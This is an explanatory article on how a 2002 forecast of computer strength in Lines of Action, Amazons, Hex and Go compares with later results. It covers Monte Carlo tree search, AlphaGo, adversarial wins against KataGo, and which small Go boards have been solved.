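These three games have far fewer serious players than chess or bridge, so "the best human" is a weaker and less certain standard. In chess, many professionals compete for the title and a rating system ranks them. In a game with few dedicated players, a program might beat the champion because few people have studied the game deeply, or it might never face the strongest player because that person doesn't enter tournaments.

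Program developers have instead met mainly at the Computer Olympiads. *ICGA Journal* described YL and MONA, both from the University of Alberta, as the best Lines of Action programs around 2004. MONA used much more knowledge of the game than YL to evaluate positions and was 22 times slower. MIA was close behind. Mark Winands had developed it with van den Herik and Uiterwijk, two of the three forecasters. They ran 24,000 games between four versions of MIA, and the newest won at least 75% of its games against the older ones.

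This shows that MIA was improving, but a program can easily beat its predecessor and still be weaker than a person. If the forecasters knew how MIA compared with the best human players, their grade for Lines of Action may have been better informed than these results suggest. *The Computer Olympiads 1989–2021* lists no Lines of Action results after 2017, so its record of later Olympiads doesn't show whether programs kept improving, even against each other.

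Amazons was one of the most popular Olympiad games, with 19 contests by 2021, including one in 2010. These contests compared programs only with each other, so a win doesn't show how a program would fare against the human champion.

How strong programs became at Hex also depends on the size of the board, which Hsu's version of the forecast does not give. Researchers had solved every opening on the 8×8 board by 2009, so a program using their solution could not lose from a winning opening position. On that board, programs had exceeded the forecast. The 2010 Olympiad used an 11×11 board, where perfect play was still unknown. The organisers added 13×13 in 2015 and 19×19 in 2021, but larger boards are harder for people too, so these additions do not show whether programs or people were ahead.

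## Was the forecast wrong about Go?

The forecast was right about full-size Go. Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck expected programs to play at amateur level on the 19×19 board in 2010, and programs did. The forecasters also placed 19×19 Go among the games that no method of the time could solve, and nobody has solved it since. AlphaGo's wins over the world's best players in 2016 and 2017 came after the forecast's deadline and did not establish the result of perfect play.

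### The two Go entries

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. They capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and the winner is whoever occupies or surrounds more of the board at the end. A weaker player can start with extra stones, so Go already has the kind of handicap that David Levy wanted for measuring chess programs.

Go programs were very weak when the forecast appeared. The computer scientist Keh-Hsun Chen rated the best of them as intermediate amateurs in the *ICGA Journal* (Vol. 25, No. 4, 2002). A book review in the same issue describes a game in which Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the leading programs a 29-stone head start and still won easily. Handicaps between people rarely exceed nine stones.

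Amateur ranks rise from high kyu numbers down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upward. Hsu puts the best programs between 4 and 1 kyu in 2008, at 1 dan in 2010 and at 3 dan in 2011. In March 2012 the program Zen won two games against a professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, but with a head start of five stones in one and four in the other.

"Amateur" describes the Go programs of 2010 more naturally than "grand master", which suggests near-professional strength. A program that took a four-stone handicap against a professional in 2012 was well short of that. But "grand master" is defined as beating most human players, and a 1-dan amateur beats most people who play Go. The literal definition would therefore put the programs of 2010 one grade above the forecast.

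The forecasters were bolder about 9×9 Go, where they expected programs to equal the best human. In *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (2009), van der Werf and Winands described the best 9×9 programs as challenging opponents for professionals. That meets the "grand master" grade, so the forecast was at most one grade too high. It is hard to say whether programs had equalled the best player, partly because professionals compete on the full-size board and have no comparable ranking for the small one.

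### When people expected a program to win

Few people in the field expected quick progress on the full board. Chen wrote in 2002 that computer Go needed new ideas, and thought programs were unlikely in the foreseeable future to match the way strong players read a position. In a 2004 editorial in *ICGA Journal* (Vol. 27, No. 1), van den Herik expected slow, step-by-step progress in chess, Chinese chess, shogi and Go until at least 2010, and for longer in Go. He was right, but his prediction was easy to satisfy because he gave no date for a win over the best human players.

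Levy, who had correctly named 1997 as the first year in which a program would beat a reigning world chess champion, expected programs to reach world champion level at Go in about 2035. He explained why in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, written in early 2016, when AlphaGo had beaten the European champion but had not yet played Lee Sedol. Go has 361 possible opening moves, compared with 20 in chess. Strong Go players also often cannot explain why one position is better than another. They may say that a player's stones have better "shape", which a programmer cannot turn into a rule.

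Levy conceded in the same article that he had been wrong. His date was about 19 years too late. In his argument about shape, he assumed that experts would have to explain their knowledge of Go to programmers in words, but AlphaGo learned from examples of play and from the results of games.

Van den Herik recalls that by the late 2000s, some Go watchers thought computers would master the game within the next decade, while others expected it to take two decades or more. The optimists had seen programs improve rapidly with a new kind of search.

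### Monte Carlo tree search

A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a formula. Even counting the pieces gives a useful score. In Go, all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may depend on stones far across the board. Chen blamed Go's difficulty for computers on both the lack of a good scoring formula and the number of moves, over 200 in an average position. Van den Herik argued in 2018 that alpha-beta search, the look-ahead method used in chess, failed in Go because programs could not evaluate positions correctly, and that many people had wrongly blamed the number of moves.

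The French researcher Bruno Bouzy found a way to evaluate Go positions without a formula. His program Indigo played random moves from a position to the end of the game, where the score is easy to count. It repeated this many times and used the average result as its evaluation.

Indigo finished only in the middle of the field at Computer Olympiads. Random sampling can make a move look excellent when most replies to it are bad, even if one reply refutes it, because a random opponent seldom finds that reply.

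In 2006 Rémy Coulom presented a method that combined the sampling with a growing tree of positions. This became Monte Carlo tree search, which works as follows:

1. The program starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing at each step a move that has done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. It plays the game out from there with random or lightly guided moves.
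4. It records the result at every position it passed through in the tree.
5. After thousands of repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The first step needs a rule for balancing good results against lack of information. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári supplied one, called UCT. For each move, the program calculates

w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the move, w is the number of those games it won, N is the number of times it has visited the position, and c is a constant that controls how much it explores. It picks the move with the highest total.

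Suppose c is 1 and there are two moves. Move A has won 60 of 100 games, and move B has won 5 of 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries B, even though A has the better record. If B has still won only half its games after 100 tries, both moves get the same bonus, 0.23, and the program goes back to A.

The same rule applies to the opponent's moves, with wins counted from the opponent's side. If one reply refutes a move, the search gradually concentrates on that reply, and the move's average falls. This corrects the weakness of purely random sampling.

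In 2008 Chaslot, Winands, Uiterwijk, van den Herik and Bouzy described the method as a general framework. Two of the three forecasters therefore helped develop the technique that took Go programs beyond the level they had predicted for 2010. Other programmers added knowledge of Go to guide the sampling, and the program MoGo attracted particular attention.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, built by Google-owned DeepMind, kept the tree search and added neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose settings a computer adjusts to fit examples. One network learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Another learned from such games to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

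The networks changed two parts of the search. When AlphaGo moved down the tree, it favoured moves that the first kind of network gave a high probability, so it spent little time on moves that no good player would consider. When it reached a new position, it combined the estimated chance of winning with the result of a quick playout and passed the combined figure back up the tree as before.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in autumn 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat the world champion, Ke Jie, 3–0. All three matches were played without a handicap. Later in 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, beat an earlier version 100–0. Go programs had gone from 3-dan amateur to over champion level in about six years.

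The second game against Lee shows how the parts worked together. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that DeepMind's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's 37th move. A program that only imitated people would almost never have chosen it, but AlphaGo's search could choose such a move if it rated the resulting positions highly enough. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

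This history mostly supports van den Herik's diagnosis. The number of legal moves in Go hasn't changed, yet programs improved greatly once they could judge positions better. But AlphaGo also used a network to narrow down the moves, so the number of moves was probably part of the problem too.

Dean describes AlphaGo as a combination of fairly standard pieces. AlphaGo's tree search did not yet exist in 2002, but people already knew that a neural network could learn to judge positions by playing against itself. TD-Gammon had done this for backgammon, and the book that reprinted the forecast also contained an article about TD-Gammon. The forecasters could hardly have known that the same idea would work for Go once researchers had much larger networks and a suitable search.

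### Why AlphaGo did not solve Go

AlphaGo estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win, but it does not prove the outcome. A solver has to handle every reply the opponent could make, even absurd ones, as the solvers of checkers and Othello did.

Even on a tiny Go board, an estimate that looks reliable can be wrong. Human analysts believed that the first player, Black, wins by 5 points on a 3×7 board, and the 2002 survey gave that value. Van der Werf and Winands found that Black can capture everything and win by 21. Their program found the 5-point win when it searched 23 moves ahead, and found nothing better until it searched 39 moves ahead.

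Strong programs also make mistakes on the full board. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that Wang and colleagues trained opponents to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available program that is much stronger than any human. These opponents won over 99% of their games when KataGo chose moves without searching, and over 97% when it did some searching.

By Allis's reasoning, a program that had solved Go would never lose a match if it played both colours equally often, so it could not have such a record. KataGo is far better than people on average, but its losses show that it still badly misjudges certain positions.

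Handicap games show roughly how far ahead of people such programs are. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. The head start was worth 18½ points and gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning before the first move. That estimate does not allow for human mistakes, and Shin still lost one of the three games. The result was a surprise because KataGo had previously dominated professionals at this handicap, according to the same report.

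### The largest boards solved

Researchers have solved only very small Go boards. The table gives the main results, with Black's winning margin in points under perfect play.

| Board | Intersections | Black wins by | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 25 | 25 | Weakly in 2003, strongly in 2024 |
| 4×7 | 28 | 28, or 12 under superko | 2009 and 2026 |
| 5×6 | 30 | 4 | 2009 |
| 3×10 | 30 | 8 under superko | 2026 |
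| 6×6 | 36 | Unknown | Unsolved |

Van der Werf solved the 5×5 board with van den Herik and Uiterwijk, two of the forecasters. The computation took 2.7 hours in 2003 and less than 15 minutes by 2009. The later program corrected other values in the 2002 survey, which had relied on human analysis. It found that 4×6 is a win by 8 points instead of 1, and that 5×6 is a win by 4 instead of a tie.

The value of a board can depend on the repetition rule. Most of the earlier solutions used a simple rule that bars a player from immediately retaking a single stone. Superko, which is common in computer Go, forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. On the 4×7 board, superko saves some of White's stones and cuts Black's margin from 28 points to 12.

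Superko also makes solving harder. A move may be legal after one sequence of play and illegal after another, even if both lead to the same position, so a solver cannot safely reuse a stored result. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* gives a condition under which it can, which requires in part that the winning side never need to create a position that has already occurred. If superko rules out a move for the losing side, that side only has fewer options, so the proof still holds. On a 3×7 board, reusing results in this way cut the work by a factor of about 6,000.

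The 6×6 board is still unsolved, although in 2009 van der Werf and Winands thought that programs like theirs should be able to solve it within five years. In 2023 Müller still listed it as a near-term challenge, and in October 2026 *Solving Go under Positional Superko* called it beyond reach without a qualitative advance. Yet the same paper estimates that solving it would take at least 10¹⁴ search steps, or about 50 days on one of the machines it used, which is modest compared with the computing used to solve Othello. If that estimate is roughly right, 6×6 could be solved soon, but the failed 2009 prediction is a reason for caution.

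Neural networks can help solve games if they are trained to look for short proofs, which a network trained to win does not necessarily do. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* describes a "proof cost network", which learns to predict how much work a proof will take, so that the solver can first try the line likely to need the least work. Researchers have used it on 7×7 Killall-Go, in which White wins by keeping a single group alive anywhere on the board. This is an easier goal than working out the best score in ordinary Go.

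The 2026 superko solver uses a simpler learned model, with 14 features, to decide which positions to examine first. The model cut the number of search steps by a factor of 2.8 compared with a hand-made rule. Bad predictions would slow the solver down but could not make its answer wrong, because only a completed proof settles a position. KataGo's opening analyses for 7×7, by contrast, are estimates, though they may be close to perfect.

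Savings of this size make little difference on the full board. The work needed to solve Go grows about tenfold for every two or three extra intersections. Even at tenfold for every three, 9×9 Go would take about 10²⁹ steps and 19×19 Go more than 10¹²⁰, compared with roughly 10¹⁸ positions searched for Othello. Extrapolating this far from boards of 30 intersections is very crude, but the estimate would have to be too high by an enormous factor for current methods to solve full-size Go.
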